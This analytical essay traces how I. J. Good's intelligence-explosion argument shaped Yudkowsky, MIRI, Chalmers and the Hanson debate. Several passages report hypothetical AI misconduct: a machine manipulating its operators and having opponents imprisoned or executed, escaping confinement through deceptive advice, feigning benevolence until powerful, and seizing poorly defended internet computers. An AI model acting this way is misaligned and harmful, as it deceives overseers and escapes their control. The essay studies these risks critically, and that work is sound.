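# I. J. Good's influence on Yudkowsky, MIRI, Bostrom and modern AI risk arguments

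## What I. J. Good argued about ultraintelligent machines

An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that would follow if machines became good enough to design better machines, which then designed still better ones. The British statistician Irving John Good named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The idea now underlies many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, including those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that he co-founded, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good's own version is one paragraph long, and later writers kept only some parts of it.

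Most people now write "superintelligence" instead of Good's "ultraintelligent machine", meaning an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every domain. In recursive self-improvement, the process that drives the intelligence explosion, an AI improves the abilities that it or its successor will use to make the next improvement. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) use that term and explain it with Good's paragraph. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is hard if it is very fast, soft if it is gradual, and local if it happens inside a single project.

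Good (1916–2009) took a Cambridge doctorate in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He was the main statistician there in teams led by Alan Turing and others, according to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). He was a Bayesian when few statisticians were, treating probabilities as degrees of belief to revise as evidence comes in. In the 1960s he also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Virginia Tech, his later university.

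### The argument of 1965

Good makes the argument in three sentences. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
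5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make,
7. on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are fairly sound. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best machine that human designers can build. It is a far better designer than they are, so it should be able to build a machine better than itself, unless it is already near some upper limit. But this argument supports only one round of improvement, and an intelligence explosion requires many.

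Good gives no argument for step 4. He writes "unquestionably" and cites three of his own earlier pieces. He leaves out the premise that each improvement makes the next one possible, and that the gains do not shrink or take longer and longer to find.

Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. After fifty generations, the latest machine is over a hundred times as capable as the first (1.1 to the power of 50 is about 117). If instead the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, improvement never stops but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Or suppose each gain stays at 10 per cent but each redesign takes twice as long as the one before. Then the elapsed time must roughly double for each further 10 per cent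 gain, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Good's stated premises are compatible with all three cases. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated one version of the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis.

Good's own paper also points to a problem with step 2. Machine design is an intellectual activity, but it may not be only that. A few paragraphs earlier, Good says that getting the design of the first machine right will depend on "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". Experiments take time and equipment. A cleverer designer might need fewer of them, but Good gives no reason to think it would need none. If it still needs some, the time they take limits how fast the intelligence explosion can happen.

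Good considered one way the chain might break. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This is the closest the paper comes to literal *self*-improvement, since its main argument is about machines that build other machines.

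Step 7, the docility proviso, requires a machine willing to explain how to control it. This is an odd condition, because people would have to rely on the honesty of the machine they are trying to control. Good doesn't say how anyone would get a docile machine, and he leaves the proviso out when he repeats the "last invention" line in his conclusions. The film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the passage almost always drop the proviso too, though the novelist Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

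### What the rest of the paper is about

Barrat also notes that most retellings omit the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." People now cite the paper mostly as a warning, but it opens with a call to build the machine soon. Good barely defends this claim. The closest he comes to giving a reason is saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve social problems, including those it had created.

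Good tries to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth in money. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good thinks the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The estimate is a joke, but the caveat that the value could be negative is serious. Good next considers whether the human race might become redundant, whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle one that has become obsolete. If the sign is uncertain, the size of the number is no reason to hurry, and Good never reconciles this with his opening line.

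All of this takes up about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages. Most of the rest is a theory of meaning and memory in the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that thinking is the activity of "cell assemblies", large groups of neurons that fire together. Good adds subassemblies, smaller groups that keep reverberating after the assembly has fired and so prime whatever is associated with it. On this theory, the meaning of a statement is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active.

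Good argues that the brain works with meanings because storing them takes far fewer links than storing wordings. He supposes that every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways. A memory that links wordings to wordings then needs 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while a memory that links meanings needs one. He concludes that the machine, too, will have to work with meanings. He also notes that the brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, and he doubts that a machine could match human recall without doing the same. So he expects the first ultraintelligent machine to be massively parallel, and probably a very large artificial neural network that learns language from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. That guess has held up well, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it or on his subassembly theory of the brain.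 He uses the brain theory to say what the *first* machine might look like, and about the later ones he asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good was also responding to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agrees that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But if anyone could build one, he thinks it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the cost. Much of his argument depends on this guess, because the definition in step 1 starts from a machine already far above every human, and Good gives no other explanation of how to get there from human level. He gives no calculation to support the guess.

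Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1958 he had also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. The failed twentieth-century forecast is weak evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, since better-than-even odds leave plenty of room for being wrong. It is also slight evidence against the paper's opening sentence, since humanity got through the Cold War without the machine. It doesn't test his claim that an explosion follows if such a machine exists, because none was built.

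### Turing, von Neumann and the lecture at IBM

Turing had anticipated parts of Good's argument. In 1951 he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. The quotation appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and then ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, which suggests that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Neither passage includes Good's loop, in which machines design their own successors.

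The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to describing the loop. In 1949 lectures, which lukeprog also quotes, he said that below a "critical size" automata can only produce simpler automata, while above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. He was discussing complexity, though, not intelligence. A colleague also reported that he spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress taken very far.

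If Good got the idea from either Turing or von Neumann, Turing is the likelier source. According to Barrat, Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley, although he does not say who thought of what. Good's wording resembles von Neumann's, since Good used both "critical size" and "explosion" a decade later. But those words were common after the atomic bomb, and the only von Neumann work in Good's reference list from that time is a different one, which Good cites on getting reliable behaviour out of unreliable parts.

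Good predicted an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Nearly all of it concerns neurons and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. On the last page, Good says that once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. He was thus already asserting the crucial step without arguing for it in 1958. Barrat dates Good's look at the perceptron to 1960 and the origin of the intelligence explosion idea to the talks in 1962, but the lecture shows that both dates are too late.

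In some ways Good is more worried in this early lecture. He says the explosion may lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing will be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". The docility proviso of 1965 is a different safeguard, under which people have to hope for a machine that will tell them how to control it.

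In the lecture, Good also made an argument about what people now call takeoff speed, which he did not repeat in the famous paragraph. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near the critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The premise has not held up well, at least if narrow systems count. Barrat lists neural networks used in speech recognition, credit approval and robot control, which are useful but nowhere near designing their own successors. By Good's reasoning, that suggests a slower takeoff than he feared.

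Good's 1962 chapter "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" is milder in tone. Barrat quotes Good as expecting the machines to give useful political and economic advice, and as adding that they would need to do so to compensate for the problems created by their own existence. The problems Good names are overpopulation, after the machines eliminate disease, and unemployment, after they design cheap robots.

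### From switching it off to "extinction"

Good returned to the question of control in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he thought it too simple to say that people could always switch it off. He showed why with a story, which lukeprog reproduces. In it, the machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

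Early in this story, the machine only gives reasonable-sounding advice. People follow it, so the machine does not need to break out of anything. This makes the docility proviso look much weaker than it did in 1965, because a machine that tells its owners how to keep it under control is also giving advice, and they may have no way to tell that advice from the kind in the story. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", "just as we should with politicians", but he did not explain how to inspect it.

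Good proposed an association to study ultraintelligent machines, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. He reasoned that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon deserved attention, because the consequences, good or bad, would be enormous. No such association came out of the paper, which people interested in AI risk rediscovered only around 2012.

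In the 1970 paper, Good also takes human extinction seriously as a possible outcome but does not assume it is the worst one, a position that is hard to imagine in a modern plea for AI safety. If machines took over and people died out, and if machines cannot be conscious, there would be "only a zombie world", complicated and pointless. Good gives that world a utility of zero, which he considers better than the negative utility of many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

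By 1982 Good was wondering how to make a machine ethical when philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. In the passage lukeprog quotes, one approach he thought "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This repeats the docility proviso in another form and has the same flaw, because people would have to trust the machine's answer before they had any assurance about the machine. His own story from 1970 is a fairly good reason not to trust it.

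In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and it stayed among his papers until his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat after Good's death. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he says he wrote during the Cold War, and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that we are lemmings and that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

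Barrat presents this as a U-turn. Good did change his view, but "suspects" is a cautious word for a Bayesian, and he had listed extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier. In 1998 he gave a new reason for the danger, which was that people would keep building the machines because their rivals were building them. In 1959 and 1970 he had attributed the danger to what the machines would want. The 1998 statement reached readers too late to shape the first decade of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject, which began around 2000 and had Good's 1965 paragraph to draw on instead.

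## Yudkowsky's recursive self-improvement and the debate with Robin Hanson

Good's argument probably reached Yudkowsky through the novelist Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, quotes the 1965 paragraph, including the docility proviso. Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism of Good is a bit unfair, since he had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958 and had imagined a machine imprisoning its opponents in 1970. Vinge cited only the 1965 paper for the runaway itself.

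Vinge also addressed the speed of the runaway, which Good's paragraph does not. He expected smarter entities to create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He then argued that nobody could safely confine such a machine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This is a better argument against relying on the docility proviso than the remark about rabbits, and it resembles Good's own 1970 story.

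### Whom Yudkowsky credited

Yudkowsky was writing about the Singularity, Vinge's name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, four years before he co-founded MIRI in 2000. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a new essay, "Staring into the Singularity", and promised to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". That is Vinge's theme, and Yudkowsky doesn't mention Good in the announcement. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he wrote of "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

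The essay's opening question also sounds like Vinge. In the revised version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), Yudkowsky asks what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers start doing the research. The simplest answer is that the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite. This assumes that research is all thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

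In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky called for a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and use the gain to redesign itself again. He wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first. The first sentence of Good's 1965 paper has the same urgency, but Yudkowsky does not mention Good in his opening statement of the plan. He names Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify some of its own rules, as the forerunner.

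In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky turned to how to design such an AI to be benevolent. This aim is closer to the safeguard in Good's 1958 lecture than to the docility proviso, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew the lecture.

Yudkowsky was openly crediting Good by 2007. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", which MIRI (2007) published on its blog, he separated three ideas that people had conflated. He associated Ray Kurzweil with smoothly accelerating technology and Vinge with a future that nobody can predict, and he listed Good and himself as the two advocates of the intelligence explosion. He had promised readers an incomprehensible future in 1996, but he now assigned that idea to Vinge's school and thought its strong form contradicted the strong form of his own view.

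In the strong form of the intelligence explosion, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This is a version of the premise that Good left out, so the list credits him with more than he wrote. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* credits Good more straightforwardly. It gives recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to suspect that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and cites Good's 1965 paper for it.

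Yudkowsky may well have read Good's paragraph in Vinge's essay in the 1990s. But he had the idea of a seed AI before he named Good as a precursor, so there is much better evidence that he credited Good than that Good gave him the idea.

### The protected level

Yudkowsky set out his own reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion in blog posts in 2008, many of them addressed to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts from both sides. "Foom" is informal for a takeoff that is both hard and local.

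Yudkowsky begins with what he calls an optimization process, meaning anything that can reliably hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly not produce anything that drives, so whatever reliably produces cars is an optimization process. Natural selection optimizes organisms, and humans optimize machines and ideas.

He then separates the optimizer from its products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that made them, but cats do not improve natural selection. People have likewise produced science and industry with roughly the brains the first farmers had. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays fixed the protected level. A few inventions have changed it slightly, such as sex in evolution and science in human thought, and he believes progress sped up after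 each one.

An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is like any other programming job, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If the AI finds a better one, it can install it and do the next job with a better memory.

Good's paragraph describes machines that design other machines, while Yudkowsky described a single mind that redesigns itself. Good had simply asserted that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the future to differ from the past. He argued that if all human achievements came from a nearly constant brain, history contains no example of what happens when the brain itself improves.

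### Bonds, chain reactions and the "keyhole"

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a bond. Suppose you own a $100 bond that pays 10 per cent a year, and you spend the interest. You receive $10 in the first year, $20 in total by the second and $30 by the third. The total follows

y = mt,

where t is the time in years and m is the yearly payment, here $10. After fifty years you have received $500 and still own the $100 bond.

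Now suppose you use every payment to buy more bonds. Your holding grows to $110, then $121, then $133.10, and after fifty years it is worth about $11,700. The income now depends on how much you already have, so the equation becomes

dy/dt = my,

where m is now the interest rate. For a starting amount of 1, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is exponential growth. The bond is no better than before, and the whole difference comes from feeding the output back in.

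Yudkowsky used this example to show that adding a feedback loop can change the kind of growth, so people can't simply extend the old curve. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such an equation, and he now found his old question about computers doing the research "horrifyingly naive".

It doesn't yet give an explosion, since money in a savings account also grows exponentially, and that isn't foom. Yudkowsky then borrows an example from nuclear physics, in which a tiny difference in feedback decides whether a reaction grows or dies out. If each neutron in a reactor produces 1.0006 new neutrons on average, the reaction is about 400 times its original size after 10,000 rounds. With an average of 0.9994, it shrinks to a quarter of one per cent of its original size over the same number of rounds.

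Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to work the same way. He thought that either each improvement would add too little to produce the next and the process would stop, or the gains would build on each other and the AI's abilities would grow explosively, which he called "foom". A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through an "extremely narrow" keyhole.

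Yudkowsky's two real examples of self-improving programs both stopped improving. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can optimize itself once and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but running it again gains nothing. Eurisko improved some of its own rules, made a few more changes and stalled. Yudkowsky argued that these programs were far worse at designing programs than the humans who wrote them, and that an AI with enough ability would keep improving itself. That is plausible, but in 2008 he had no example of a program with that ability.

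Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would not diminish came from evolution. Natural selection pushed on ancestral brains with roughly constant force, and it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. So he saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. This is decent evidence about how intelligence reached that level, but weak evidence about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky allowed that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. Hanson had already argued in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first, so becoming more productive can get harder as the easy ones run out.

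The keyhole also looks wider once you write down some equations. Suppose an AI's ability y starts at 1 and grows at the rate

dy/dt = y^a,

where a measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If a is 1, this is the reinvested bond, and y reaches about 22,000 at time 10. If a is 2, y becomes infinite at time 1. If a is ½, y reaches only 36 at time 10, but it keeps growing for ever. Every value of a between 0 and 1 gives this kind of undramatic growth, which neither stops nor explodes.

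Yudkowsky's claim was partly about pace, though. He doubted that a machine would happen to improve at a speed that suits humans, and he counted slow enough progress as flat. That doubt is reasonable, given how much faster transistors are than neurons. But whether it is correct depends on how quickly machines can do research, which the feedback loop alone doesn't determine.

### What Hanson accepted

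Early in the debate, Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk. He also agreed that some people should be working on how to make it friendly.

Hanson expected an enormous jump in economic growth. He saw the history of life and the economy as long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Extending the pattern, he estimated that the next jump would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

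Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one AI would become far more powerful than everyone else. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come first. Yudkowsky expected the jump to take weeks or hours, and noted that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

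When Hanson summarised the disagreement, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson gave him too much credit, because Good had suggested the intelligence explosion and its positive feedback. He named Good again two weeks later in his main post on recursive self-improvement. Hanson answered that he knew the idea was older, but that earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of economics. The phrase "intelligence explosion" in the book's chapter titles is not evidence that the original posts drew on Good, since the 2013 edition uses it in places where those posts had "Singularity".

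Hanson's complaint is fair when applied to Good's paragraph, which mostly concerns what Hanson and Yudkowsky already agreed on. Good writes of "the first ultraintelligent machine" but doesn't say whether its owners would outpace their rivals. In his 1958 lecture, he predicted a fast change, as Yudkowsky did, but he expected it to produce a great many machines, which is closer to Hanson's position on locality.

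### UberTool and the engineers who invented the mouse

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers have found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

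He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 they showed a San Francisco audience its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, and it did not come close. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

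Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even after travelling through time to see a modern computer. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should be able to pull away from the rest of the economy when a team with such a head start could not.

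Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because better tools helped the engineers but did not change their brains. This is the obvious reply if you accept the protected level, and it identifies a real difference between Engelbart's project and a self-rewriting AI, but it doesn't address the thousands of small insights. An AI with access to its own code still has to find out which changes are improvements. As Hanson pointed out, being able to change yourself does not give you the wisdom to do it well.

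In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody fully understands why it works. He did not expect a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a perfect city and use the profits to conquer the world, because a good city depends on getting a great many details right. He thought minds were similar. Yudkowsky had already given some contrary evidence. Human and chimpanzee brains have broadly similar anatomy but very different powers, so a few changes to a mind might matter enormously. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because millions of years of smaller adaptations also separate the two species.

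### Farming, industry and the test of history

Hanson also objected that the protected level was a new, untested theory, and he tried to test it himself. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with inventions such as cells, sex, writing and science.

Hanson thought the history of farming and industry did not fit Yudkowsky's theory. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson thought farming began when people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could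 support. He also thought that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth by a similar amount, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require a much larger increase from the arrival of humans.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and admitted that he had not thought of farming when he considered major innovations. On reflection, he thought farming mattered because it supported many more brains and eventually freed some people to specialise. He also said that he was trying to measure how fast a process finds better designs, which may not show up in population or output. For example, if a new kind of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but needs 10 per cent more food, and the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolf replaces the old one and the number of wolves falls.

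The wolf example is a good one, but Yudkowsky's reply weakens his case somewhat. Hanson asked why we should expect the next change to the optimizer to cause faster growth if past changes need not show up as faster growth. Yudkowsky said that he wanted only rough qualitative predictions, and that a loose fit with history was enough for those. That's reasonable for the claim that AI would speed things up, but Hanson already accepted that claim. A takeoff within weeks, inside one project, is a much more specific prediction and needs better support.

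Yudkowsky in turn had a strong objection to Hanson's method. Hanson was extending a trend without a theory of what caused it, and human brains had been among the causes throughout the recent part. Yudkowsky argued that if engineers could think a million times faster, technology ought to progress faster too, whatever the past trend. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. That much doubt was justified, because he had only four earlier jumps to go on.

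### Why one project might pull ahead

On locality, Hanson looked at why some winners in the past had taken everything. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out all the others, while farming and industry produced far less lopsided results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, letting people copy their rivals' discoveries. If AI projects buy parts from each other, share standards and learn each other's methods, a lead should be hard to keep.

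Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but thought self-improvement would outweigh them. People can't install an AI's early gains in their own brains. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with his fellow scientists. And he thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet, gaining a lot of computing power at once, and then defend them against other AIs.

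The point about brains explains why people would fall behind, as Good had already said, but not why a second AI project could not copy the first. Secrecy and seized computers might prevent copying if the leading AI improves quickly enough, so Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depends heavily on his case for a fast one. Hanson also doubted the speed. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start building its own nanotechnology by ordering proteins through the post, Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins.

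Hanson complained early on that they could not debate much further until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly, but Yudkowsky preferred to build up to it step by step. Hanson was evidently still not satisfied by the end, since he titled his closing post "What Core Argument?" They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2013, Yudkowsky made a fuller attempt to put the argument in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which begins with the words "I. J. Good's thesis".

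## MIRI's papers on the intelligence explosion, 2010 to 2013

By 2013, Yudkowsky's institute had been using Good's work to introduce itself for at least three years. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a short statement of the institute's case, opens with Good's 1965 proposal. It then states the institute's aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

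The paper's summary of Good differs slightly from what he wrote. It describes him as proposing that machines would be "smart enough to make themselves smarter", which is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to Good's famous paragraph. Readers who knew Good only from this paper would credit him with more of Yudkowsky's theory than he proposed.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also mentioned that returns may diminish as the easy improvements run out, a problem Good skipped, but they still expected rapid progress. They thought the bottleneck was software, so once someone wrote the right program, there might already be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also pointed out that humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilization, and "possibly" the dumbest. That is a good reason to think intelligence can go well beyond ours, but it has little bearing on how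 quickly that would happen.

They warned that a dangerous AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, so that its makers wouldn't destroy it. Their answer was "Friendly AI", an AI with benevolent motivations that stay the same while it improves itself. They compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people now. An AI with good goals should refuse to change them for the same reason, provided it can predict the effects of its own changes. That condition is demanding, because the AI might have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a single catastrophic mistake.

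The institute also adopted Good's vocabulary. In 2013 it removed "Singularity" from its name. The debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, published the same year, retitles the post "Optimization and the Singularity" as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* answers its first question with Good's paragraph. The relabelling is good evidence that MIRI wanted people to associate it with Good's argument.

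### Good's forgotten papers

Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, drew attention to Good's lesser-known papers. One of them, from 1970, had been briefly famous because Good let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. But *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) was apparently the first work to cite it for its discussion of machine superintelligence. Good had also proposed an association in the paper, and by 2012 something like it had existed for twelve years.

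One reader asked Muehlhauser whether the timeline was worth his time. He replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. He said he had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he had not found one. So the institute already had the ideas in these papers, including the trouble with off switches and the need to give machines human-friendly goals. Some of these ideas may have reached the institute indirectly, but people there were not reading the papers themselves.

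### Chalmers's missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers came to write about Good partly through the institute, which invited him to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) credits Good with the basic argument. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he recalled that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he thought he had come up with the idea of an intelligence explosion on his own, although others had probably influenced him. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

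Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

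"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no "defeater" prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines.

The third premise is Good's leap. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis. As he stated it in 2012, if systems of a certain class become more intelligent by δ, the systems they can design also become more intelligent by δ. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale and build a machine that scores 110. If δ stays at 10, that machine can build one that scores 120, which can build one that scores 130, and the ninetieth machine scores 1,000.

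The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each gain is much smaller than the last, the series only approaches a limit. Chalmers correctly answered that he had stipulated a minimum gain at every step. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines would achieve that minimum. The thesis also sets no limit on how long each step takes, so "within decades" needs separate support.

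McDermott's other objection came from computational complexity. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to find when the problem is large. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for solving these problems exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. McDermott argued that if they are right, no method of building AI is "extendible", Chalmers's word for a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

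Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but replied that McDermott had asked for too much. His definition requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in one of these hard classes. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to perform far better than humans, who can't solve the hard cases either. Chalmers added that he had used extendible methods only for his second premise, where a small extension is enough. These replies show that P ≠ NP does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Hard problems could still make each further gain more difficult, and Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously in 2013.

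Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because human IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive, but with a gap far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse. His article drew 26 commentaries. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among them, only three of whom addressed his arguments in detail.

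### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, written for an academic volume, is the institute's most careful overview from these years. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. They also argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

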